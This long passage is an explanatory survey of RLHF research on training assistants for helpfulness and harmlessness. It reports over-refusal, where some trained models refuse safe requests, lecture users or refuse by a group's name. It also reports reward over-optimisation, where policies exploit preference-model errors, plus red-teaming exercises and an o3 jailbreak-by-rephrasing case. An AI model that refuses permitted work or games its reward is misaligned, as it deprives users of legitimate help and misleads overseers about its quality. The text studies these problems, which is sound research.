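Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues made both comparisons on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. The 85% figure is partly due to GPT-3 responding poorly to requests given without examples. When the researchers added examples of how to follow instructions to GPT-3's prompt, raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

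Both comparisons include the effect of imitating written demonstrations. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against a full-sized model trained only on demonstrations, which is a better estimate of what the preference data and PPO added.

Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gave high-quality, helpful and honest responses. Crowdworkers compared these responses with those of Anthropic's assistant, a model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and preferred the model's about 57% of the time. The researchers cautioned that the result might not carry over to real-world tasks and that nobody had tried to expose the model's weaknesses. Crowdworkers had also supplied the comparisons used to train the model, so it may have suited their tastes better than the writers did.

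### Effects on other abilities

Training a model to please raters could make it worse at other things. Bai and colleagues tested this on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading, using models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Small models generally got worse. Except on a trivia benchmark, models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when they had to answer without examples, and about as well as before when they had examples to follow.

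The pattern was the same for programming. The researchers took models already trained on Python code and trained them further with conversations that contained very little code. Small models became worse at writing short functions, and large ones became slightly better. However, the original large model did slightly better still when given a good prompt, so the training probably made its existing skill easier to use.

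Size may not be the whole explanation, because a 52-billion-parameter model wrote nearly all the responses that raters compared. When the preference models scored smaller policies, they were therefore scoring text unlike their training data.

Ouyang and colleagues did find losses in performance on benchmarks including reading comprehension and translation from French. They greatly reduced these losses by mixing PPO updates with ordinary pretraining updates, and raters liked the responses no less. More recent experience suggests that reinforcement learning can change a model quite selectively. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning stage used mathematics prompts, and the model kept its abilities on a broad range of other tasks.

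### When a higher score stops meaning a better response

A policy can raise its score by writing better responses or by exploiting the preference model's mistakes. Over-optimisation begins when the score keeps rising but people no longer prefer the new responses to earlier ones, and it can eventually make the responses worse.

Bai and colleagues looked for this without collecting new human judgments. They split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained policies to score well on one model and used the other only to check the results.

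The two scores rose together at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the preference model used in training began to give higher scores than the other one. From that point, some of the apparent improvement came from quirks in one half of the data. Larger preference models were less prone to this problem.

This test probably underestimates the problem. Both halves contained choices by the same raters, so any taste of theirs that distorted one preference model's scores, such as a liking for confident answers, would distort the other's too.

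### Why gains follow the square root of KL

In the same experiments, Bai and colleagues noticed that for much of training, the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL. Doubling the gain in score therefore took about four times as much KL.

Their explanation concerns small changes to the policy. The starting policy has not been optimised for the score, so a small change in a good direction raises the score in proportion to its size. KL starts at its minimum of zero, so for small changes it grows with the square of the change. In the landlord example, raising the message's probability from 10% to 12% produces a KL of 0.0021. Raising it to 14% instead doubles the gain in score but produces a KL of 0.0080, nearly four times as much.

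The researchers conjectured that this pattern might indicate when training is drawing out behaviour the model already had, and that a departure from it might mark the start of new behaviour. If the lines for models of different sizes are parallel, as they appeared to be, developers could also save compute by using a small model to predict the results for a large one.

### Measuring over-optimisation

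The square-root pattern describes the score that the policy is trained to raise, not the quality of its responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured both by replacing human raters with a preference model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the smaller models and used the large model to score the policies' responses.

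The true score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of KL, the researchers found that these formulas fitted the gain in true score:

$$\text{best-of-n sampling: } d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{PPO: } d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the preference model. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at $d = a/b$. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.2, for example, the gain would peak at about 1,400 samples, and taking more would make the chosen responses worse. The best-of-n formula, derived using up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

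Larger preference models had a smaller $b$, so the policy could gain more before its true score fell. More comparisons helped too, but preference models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less, but their true score peaked at almost the same KL as that of smaller ones.

PPO used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a KL that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. PPO also reached a higher peak.

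Gao and colleagues explain the shape of these curves with two kinds of error. The first is random noise in the preference model's scores. The highest-scoring responses score well partly because noise raised their scores. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, only half of any gain in score is real. This noise makes the true score rise more slowly than the preference model's score, but it can't make the true score fall.

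The fall comes from responses unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the preference model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra length stops helping.

The KL penalty may do less to prevent over-optimisation than intended. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the true score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given KL divergence, but cites no experiment.

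DPO has no separate preference model to exploit, yet its results also get worse with too much optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality with GPT-4's judgments and found that the PPO formula fitted DPO and similar methods well. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

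### How many comparisons a policy needs

Recent work asks how far a policy can safely move given the number of comparisons behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show mathematically that with $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

The analysis treats the true quality of each response as a random draw from a bell curve. While the allowed KL divergence $K$ is below $\log M$, increasing it allows a better policy. Beyond that point, the comparisons limit how good the policy can get, and more optimisation risks exploiting the preference model's errors.

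Extra data therefore helps only a little. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the largest possible gain by about 40%, and doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising the KL limit by only about 0.7.

The researchers tested the data part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters. They trained smaller preference models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, and recorded the best true score each could achieve by choosing from up to 8,192 responses. The square root of $\log M$ accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in these scores. The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels, which is roughly how often human raters disagree. For the smallest preference models, though, $\log M$ without the square root fitted about equally well.

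Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and no people judged the results. Their formula is best used as a guide to how quickly the benefits of more data shrink, not to set the KL limit for a real assistant.

### Retraining on fresh comparisons

A preference model is least reliable on responses better than those it learned from, and a successful policy produces more and more of them. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by repeating the whole process about once a week:

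1. Train the best policy they could and have raters compare its responses.
2. Add these comparisons to the existing data.
3. Train a new preference model on all the data, and a new policy against that model.

Training also makes a policy's responses less varied, so raters would have been comparing similar responses. The researchers therefore had raters talk to several versions of the policy at once, from different weeks and different points in training.

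Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new preference model, its true score should be higher by

$$b\,d \log k$$

Five rounds would add $1.6\,b\,d$ and ten would add $2.3\,b\,d$, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same across rounds and that the distances can be added together. The researchers did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds are very short.

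Crowdworkers clearly preferred Anthropic's weekly-updated assistant to an earlier one trained without updates. But the updated assistant had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a fairer test. They trained one policy on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first batch, whose responses came from the original prompted model, and another on about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Both policies had about the same amount of data and the same settings, and neither was trained on harmlessness comparisons. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on all three batches.

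The result is good evidence that comparisons of better responses are more useful than the same number of comparisons of weaker ones. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the weekly updates. A third of the mixture came from the second batch, whose responses were the best of several samples and required no reinforcement learning. The raters had also probably improved by the later batches.

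## How training for harmlessness differs

Bai and colleagues used the same method to train Anthropic's assistant for harmlessness as for helpfulness, but gave raters a very different task. The model learned much less from the resulting data about what a good response looks like.

### Provoking harm and choosing the worse response

In the harmlessness task, raters tried to make the model misbehave, a practice called red-teaming. They might ask for help planning a bank robbery or try to get the model to use abusive language. They saw two responses at each turn, as in the helpfulness task, but picked the more harmful one. The researchers warned them about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

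| | Helpfulness task | Harmlessness task |
|---|---|---|
| What the rater writes | Requests for help | Attempts to provoke harm |
| What the rater picks | The more helpful and honest response | The more harmful response |
| Where the conversation goes | On from the better response | On from the worse response |
| Comparisons collected | About 118,000 | About 44,000 |
| Comparisons of responses from RLHF models | About 22,000 | None |

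In training, the response that the rater passed over counts as the preferred one.

Helpfulness conversations tend to improve as they go on, while red-teaming conversations get worse. Suppose a rater asks how to read a colleague's private email, and the model produces two responses, a refusal and a vague hint. The rater picks the hint and asks for more detail. The model has begun to help, and the next comparison may be between two bad answers. Bai and colleagues concluded that, beyond the first turn, models could learn from their data what not to do, but the data contained no examples of a sophisticated response to a harmful request.

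The researchers had chosen this design so that raters could fully explore the model's weaknesses, which suited their other research on harmful behaviour. Early versions of the task had instead asked raters to provoke harm while choosing the less harmful response, which confused some raters so much that they made mistakes. The researchers still recommended that other developers have raters choose the better response, and planned to do so themselves, with clearer instructions.

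### Why refusal is an easy optimum

Helpfulness has no obvious upper limit. A message to a landlord, for example, can almost always be clearer, better judged in tone or better suited to the tenant's situation. But if someone asks how to build a bomb, replying "I can't answer that" avoids nearly all the harm, and the same reply works for every other harmful request. To score well on harmlessness, a model only has to recognise which requests are harmful.

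Telling harmful prompts from ordinary ones appears to be fairly easy. Bai and colleagues measured how far a model's internal representation of each prompt lay from its representations of ordinary helpfulness prompts. When they used no harmful examples, this distance was greater for a random red-teaming prompt than for a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, the method ranked the red-teaming prompt as more unusual 94% of the time. The two sets of prompts covered quite different subjects, though, so the test doesn't show that a model can separate harmful requests from safe ones that resemble them.

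Policies from an earlier stage of the project had learned to refuse too much. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range that the preference model gave to responses in its data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. These policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

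More data of the same kind would not have fixed this, because a refusal that already counts as the least harmful response is hard to improve on. Bai and colleagues proposed a different target, the "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. Explanations vary in quality, so raters would again have better and worse responses to compare. In the meantime, they partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which made refusal less dominant but didn't teach the model to refuse more skilfully.

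Rare failures also matter more for harmlessness. A dull email does the user little harm, but one set of usable weapon instructions could outweigh thousands of good refusals. Bai and colleagues used the preference model's score directly as the reward. They suggested that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve a model's worst responses, but did not test this.

### Harms that a rater can't see

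Helpfulness mainly concerns the person asking, and a rater can imagine being that person. Harm often depends on what the user does next and may affect people outside the conversation.

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, raters at first marked whether each response was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Toxic text would be harmful coming from a chatbot, for example, but useful for training a program to detect toxicity. Guessing was harder because the prompts came from a web page where customers tried out the models, not from finished products. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether a response contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Raters could answer most of these from the text itself.

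The researchers postponed deciding what the model should do when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so their raters put helpfulness first in the training data but not in the final evaluation. They explained that teaching the model to refuse would involve difficult design decisions, partly because risks vary by application. They also worried that a model trained to refuse some instructions would start refusing harmless ones.

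### An audit of Anthropic's harmlessness data

Anthropic did not define harm for its raters, partly because it wanted varied data. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examined the resulting dataset, in which some red-teaming prompts concerned violent crime and others were barely adversarial, such as a question about what the model would write in alphabet soup. The dataset gives them all equal weight. The "safety bundle" is the practice of treating problems such as privacy leaks, criminal advice and religious prejudice as a single quality, even though they may need different remedies and expertise.

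The researchers then read 4,200 conversations from the harmlessness data and classified the response that counted as less harmful.

| Category | Share | What the response does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Fails to answer, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers the harmful request or expresses a harmful opinion |

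The responses in the last group aren't necessarily labelling errors. A rater who sees two harmful responses can only say which is worse, and a preference model can still learn from that. But the table supports Bai and colleagues' diagnosis that the data contains few good examples. It also suggests that a model could learn to avoid harm by failing to understand the question. The researchers classified the responses themselves, and only one of them read each conversation.

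They also chose three small, older models that had not had extensive safety training, and trained one copy of each on Anthropic's helpfulness data alone and another on the full dataset. They tested these on XSTest, which contains unsafe requests and safe ones that can look unsafe, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

| Model | Training data | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts |
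|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full dataset | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full dataset | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full dataset | 62.5% | 26.0% |

Over-refusal varied by group: on safe questions that differed only in the group they mentioned, GPT-2 Large trained on the full dataset refused 92% of those about African Americans but 20% of those about older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming data, and "old" and "young" more often in the helpfulness data, so a model may learn to treat a group's name as a sign of a harmful request. When the researchers removed all conversations whose prompts contained such words, refusals fell for almost every group.

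These percentages may not apply to large assistants. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they probably included some confused replies. They also began by training the models to imitate the preferred responses, and in the harmlessness data most of these were unhelpful or harmful. Anthropic's policies learned only from a preference model's scores, which exposed them less directly to these flaws. Still, the over-refusal resembles what Bai and colleagues saw in much larger models. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that poor data is partly responsible for such failures, which researchers often blame on an inevitable conflict between helpfulness and safety.

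### Replacing harm labels with written principles

In its next project, Anthropic wrote down its definition of harm. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) explained in *Constitutional AI* that raters had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. An assistant trained on the raters' choices often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

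The researchers kept human labels for helpfulness but used none for harmlessness. Instead, they wrote 16 principles for choosing between responses, along with a similar set for criticising and revising them. One asks which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Training had two stages:

1. **Revision.** A model trained only for helpfulness answered a red-teaming prompt. It then criticised its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, and repeated this up to four times. In one example, the model first recommended an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi, then revised its answer to advise against this as an invasion of privacy. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers and on ordinary helpful responses.
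2. **AI comparisons.** The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each red-teaming prompt, and another language model judged which fitted a randomly chosen principle better. The researchers trained a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning as before.

The labels recorded the judging model's confidence in its choice, which worked much better than recording the choice alone. When the model reasoned in writing first, its confidence was close to 100% for nearly every answer. In that case, the researchers limited the confidence to between 40% and 60%, because the trained assistant otherwise gave more extreme responses.

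At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers found assistants trained on AI harm labels less harmful than older assistants trained on human harm labels. The new assistants were also almost never evasive. However, the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The raters who labelled the older assistants' training data had no such instruction, so the older assistants learned a different standard from the one used to test them. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a better definition of harmlessness, not just from the switch to AI labels.

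Developers can over-optimise for written principles too. Overtrained assistants scolded users or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most responses to red-teaming prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory responses seemed to help, and took far less work than collecting thousands of new human labels. The researchers had chosen the principles informally and thought a wider group should revise them before real use.

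### Turning a safety policy into rules

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the definition of harm to the judging model. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted to enforce a much more detailed policy at OpenAI. The policy specifies which requests are unsafe and how the model should respond to each kind. Requests for criminal advice get a brief refusal, requests for methods of self-harm get a refusal that acknowledges the user's emotional state, and requests to classify hateful text get a full answer.

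The researchers broke the policy down into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true. The reward for a response is then

$$R = r + w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_N\phi_N$$

where $r$ is the score from a preference model trained only for helpfulness. The researchers fitted the weights $w_i$ so that the total reward ranked example responses in the order that the policy requires. They needed people to label only 518 responses, which they used to refine the instructions for the judging model. The method depends on a capable judge: the largest model they tried assessed 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest 44%.

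For comparison, the researchers trained another model on human safety labels. The raters had months of experience with similar prompts and detailed instructions for scoring responses from 1 to 7, but the first model trained on their labels refused every safe prompt in the test. The raters had scored plenty of good refusals of unsafe requests, but only a third of the safe prompts came with an example of a bad refusal. The preference model therefore gave refusals of safe prompts almost the same score as helpful answers. Safety data caused this problem even though it made up only 1% of the preference model's training data. The researchers then added bad refusals by hand and trained the model again.

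| Training | Unsafe prompts: no disallowed content | Safe prompts: answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 69.3% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 99.8% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 96.0% | 97.0% |

Training on rules made the model slightly less safe, but it refused far fewer safe requests. The scores in the first column, for responses to 790 prompts from real users, might favour this model because they are based on similar rules. But two other automatic classifiers ranked the three models in the same order. For the second column, researchers judged responses themselves without knowing which model had written each one.

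Detailed rules can also correct for gaps in what raters know. Some raters preferred responses about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help people elsewhere. In Coyne's terms, raters and judging models that follow a detailed policy extend the designers' judgment rather than provide evidence about what people think. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. This is one reason developers have moved further towards written rules for harmlessness than for helpfulness.

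### Policies that the model reasons about

OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment to train its reasoning models o1 and o3 to consult a safety policy themselves. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Developers add the relevant policy to a prompt, and a model reasons about it before answering. Another model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune a model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for refusing when it should.

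This approach still treats safety mainly as a decision to comply or refuse, based on what the user seems to intend. For example, o3 gave full electrical specifications for igniting a firework material from a distance when a user phrased the request as a technical calculation, but refused when the user asked for the same information in more suspicious wording.

For GPT-5, OpenAI judged the safety of the response instead. The reward multiplies a safety score $s$ by a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1:

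$$R = h \times s$$

Helpfulness includes doing what the user asked, giving clear reasons for a refusal, and suggesting safe alternatives. A bare refusal of a dangerous request is therefore less helpful than one that explains the reasons and suggests a safe alternative.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
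| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A flat refusal is no longer close to the best possible response, so training still rewards the model for improving on it. When asked the firework question, GPT-5 declined to give the figures but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to write a checklist for suppliers.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing, which used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing and now depends on whether the response would make harmful action materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of car thieves' common methods, but not detailed guidance. If a user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should refuse even information the policy would otherwise allow.

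OpenAI tested the new method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, then giving both about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Yuan and colleagues report that the new method made responses safer when a request had both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe otherwise. The remaining mistakes were less severe, and the safe responses were more helpful. Another OpenAI model did most of the grading, using OpenAI's own policies, so the results show how well the model follows those policies, not whether the policies prevent harm.

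*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Its own method keeps the decision to refuse but makes the refusal more constructive. This is similar to what Bai and colleagues wanted in 2022 from a model that would respond like a hostage negotiator.

### Models trained only to be helpful

Developers have to teach much of this behaviour separately, as helpful-only models show. Bai and colleagues found these models far easier to red-team than models trained to be both helpful and harmless. In the constitutional AI experiments, Bai and colleagues tracked harmfulness with a model that predicted how harmful a person would rate each conversation. On 64 red-teaming prompts, the helpful-only model became more harmful during training, probably because it became more likely to help with dangerous tasks.

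The small models in the audit refused at most 1.4% of unsafe prompts after training on helpfulness data alone, even though Anthropic had told its helpfulness raters that a good assistant politely refuses highly inappropriate requests. The models probably refused so rarely because few people made such requests in the helpfulness task.

InstructGPT, whose raters put helpfulness first, followed both harmless and harmful instructions. It produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but much more when asked to be offensive.

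Helpfulness training can still make a model somewhat safer. Mu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for helpfulness reduced unsafe responses compared with training on demonstrations alone, even though neither stage included safety data. They suggest that helpfulness data encourages politeness, which may correlate with safer behaviour. But their helpful-only model produced disallowed content for about 31% of the unsafe prompts from real users.

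Safety researchers use helpful-only models because refusals can hide what a model can do. A helpful-only version shows more clearly what help a malicious user might get if the safeguards failed. Mu and colleagues used helpful-only models as a baseline and to write the bad responses needed for their training examples. They also used one as the judge for their rules because it identified disallowed content more precisely.

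## Training for both at once

Developers usually want a single assistant that is both helpful and harmless. Bai and colleagues trained preference models on only helpfulness or only harmlessness comparisons, then tested them on the other kind to see how far the two aims conflict.

The models did much worse than chance. If helpfulness and harmlessness were unrelated, a model trained on one would predict raters' choices about the other correctly 50% of the time. Instead, the models often gave the higher score to the response that raters had marked as worse. For example, helpfulness comparisons train a model to score detailed answers above vague ones, but when the request is for help with a burglary, the detailed answer is usually the more harmful one.

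### One preference model for both

The simplest remedy is to train one preference model on both kinds of comparison. Bai and colleagues tried mixtures from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Every mixture had 42,000 comparisons, so the amount of data didn't affect the results. They repeated this with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons worked, and worked better in larger models. The large models' average accuracy on the two kinds of comparison rose steeply as soon as the data included some of each, then changed little as the proportions varied. The small models' average accuracy rose more gradually, and a narrower range of mixtures worked well for them.

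The researchers also tried changing the weight of each kind of data in training:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on helpfulness} + \lambda \times \text{loss on harmlessness}$$

Both terms use the usual preference model loss. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed preference model may first judge whether a request is reasonable or harmful, then apply the matching standard. Larger models may be better at the first step, which would explain why they can learn two apparently opposite preferences from the same data. The researchers did not look inside the models to check this.

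Combining different kinds of data doesn't always cause a conflict. When the researchers combined their comparisons with Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries, large preference models did as well on each kind as models trained on that kind alone.

Training the preference model on a good mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data does not guarantee that the assistant will balance the two well. Bai and colleagues also had to adjust the mix of prompts in reinforcement learning to reduce over-refusal.

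### A parent's question about a painkiller

Suppose a parent asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous for a child. The policy could give only the number, refuse, or give the number with warnings and advice on when to call emergency services. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Sum with safety counted four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
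| Number only | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −4 |
| Refusal | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Number with warnings and emergency advice | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

When helpfulness and safety have equal weight, the answer with warnings scores highest. Once safety counts more than three times as much as helpfulness, the refusal scores highest, even though a worried parent learns nothing from it. When safety counts less than a quarter as much, the bare number scores highest.

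Another approach is to choose the most helpful response with a safety score of at least 0. This rules out the bare number and leaves the answer with warnings and the refusal, so the answer with warnings is chosen because it is more helpful. The refusal gets no credit for scoring further above the limit. The developer still has to choose the limit, and with a limit of 1, only the refusal would qualify.

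### Llama 2's two preference models

For Llama 2, Meta trained one preference model for helpfulness and another for safety. Its researchers thought the task would be harder for a single model, which would have to recognise adversarial prompts as well as judge responses. Separate rating tasks also let them give raters specific guidelines for each. In the safety task, raters wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and then chose the safer response, whereas Anthropic's raters had chosen the more harmful one.

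| Preference model | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy on safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% |

Each model did best on its own kind of comparison but also beat chance on the other. However, the helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons, and about 10% of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. Meta found that this 10% was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe.

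During reinforcement learning, Meta used a rule to choose which model's score counted. With both scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In Meta's tests, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The tags on risky prompts covered some of the rest.

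Under this rule, a small difference can change which standard applies. On the 0-to-1 scale, the three answers to the parent have safety scores of 0.18, 0.82 and 0.62. If Meta had tagged the question as risky, only safety would count and the refusal would win. Otherwise, all three would pass the threshold and the bare number would win on helpfulness. The answer with warnings would lose either way. Meta's real safety model might have scored it higher than the refusal, because Meta's guidelines were to explain the risks and then give further information where possible.

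Meta also tested the effect of adding safety data by training six versions of the model. Each used the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, but the safety data ranged from none to all of Meta's roughly 100,000 examples. Preference models, not people, scored the results. With more safety data, average safety scores rose a great deal and average helpfulness scores stayed the same, perhaps because there was already so much helpfulness data.

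The averages did not show that over-refusal increased with the amount of safety data. It reached only about 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness prompts, but was much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of sweet.

### Treating safety as a limit

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University turned the safety limit into a training method. Raters first judged whether each response was safe, meaning it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

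Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made raters more consistent. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% under different instructions that asked for a single overall preference. In spot checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall ones. Some of the apparent noise in overall preferences therefore probably comes from raters weighing the two qualities differently.

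The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary preference model with score $r$. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a second model, called a cost model, which gives more harmful responses a higher score $c$. Its loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma(c_{\text{worse}} - c_{\text{better}}) - \log \sigma(s_{\text{worse}}\, c_{\text{worse}}) - \log \sigma(s_{\text{better}}\, c_{\text{better}})$$

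Here "worse" means more harmful, and $s$ is 1 for a response that raters labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled safe. The first term is the usual loss for a comparison. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above 0 and those of safe responses below it. An ordinary preference model's zero point is arbitrary, which makes it hard to set a limit on safety. The two added terms solve this by making 0 the boundary between safe and harmful responses.

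Ideally, every response would have a cost of 0 or less. Dai and colleagues could not enforce this with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\text{maximise average } r \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{average } c + d \le 0$$

The developer can make the limit stricter by raising $d$. To solve this problem, the training algorithm maximises

$$\text{average } r - \lambda\,(\text{average } c + d)$$

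and adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes. If the policy is too harmful, $\lambda$ rises and safety counts for more. Once the policy is within the limit, $\lambda$ falls and training can concentrate on helpfulness.

A limit on the average cost is weaker than a limit on the cost of each response. If cost is the negative of the safety score and $d$ is 0, the best policy in the painkiller example would give the bare number a quarter of the time and the answer with warnings the rest. Its average cost would be 0, and its average helpfulness would be 1.625 instead of 1.5. Setting $d$ to 0.5 would rule out the bare number.

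Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. The share of its responses to their test prompts that raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Raters' choices also put the final model 364 Elo points ahead of the original on helpfulness and 238 ahead on harmlessness, which implies that they would prefer it about 89% and 80% of the time, respectively. Each round added new comparisons, and the later rounds added prompts from red-teaming, so the improvement doesn't come from the safety limit alone. Some of the test prompts came from the same red-teaming.

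A fairer test of the limit compared it with fixed weights, using the reward $r - \nu c$ with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still produced smaller improvements than the adjustable weight, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, some fixed weight should lead to the same best policy as the limit. The limit probably works better in practice because the algorithm finds a suitable weight automatically and can change it during training.

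Later researchers have tried to make the limit more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the finished model is to stay within its limit, and proposes a method that does. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the policy's parameters unchanged and balances helpfulness against cost as the model writes each response. These guarantees and limits depend on the cost model, whose safety classifications matched raters' labels about 86% of the time when Dai and colleagues combined data from all three rounds.

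Other methods still use weights but try to stop one aim from damaging the other. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) tested one on the open models Qwen3 and Gemma3, with five weights between 0.2 and 0.8, and found that it balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than competing methods. When the weight on harmlessness was high, its responses were slightly less harmless but much more helpful.

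### Safe completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method called safe-completion training, in which the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. For the parent's question, a reply that gave only the number might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, which would earn 0.18. A refusal that scored 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety would earn 0.1, and an answer with warnings that scored 0.8 on both would earn 0.64.

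Reinforcement learning with this reward is the second stage of training. In the first, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of three kinds of response:

- **A direct answer**, when the request is harmless.
- **A safe completion**, when the policy restricts some of the detail. The model gives general guidance without instructions that someone could act on.
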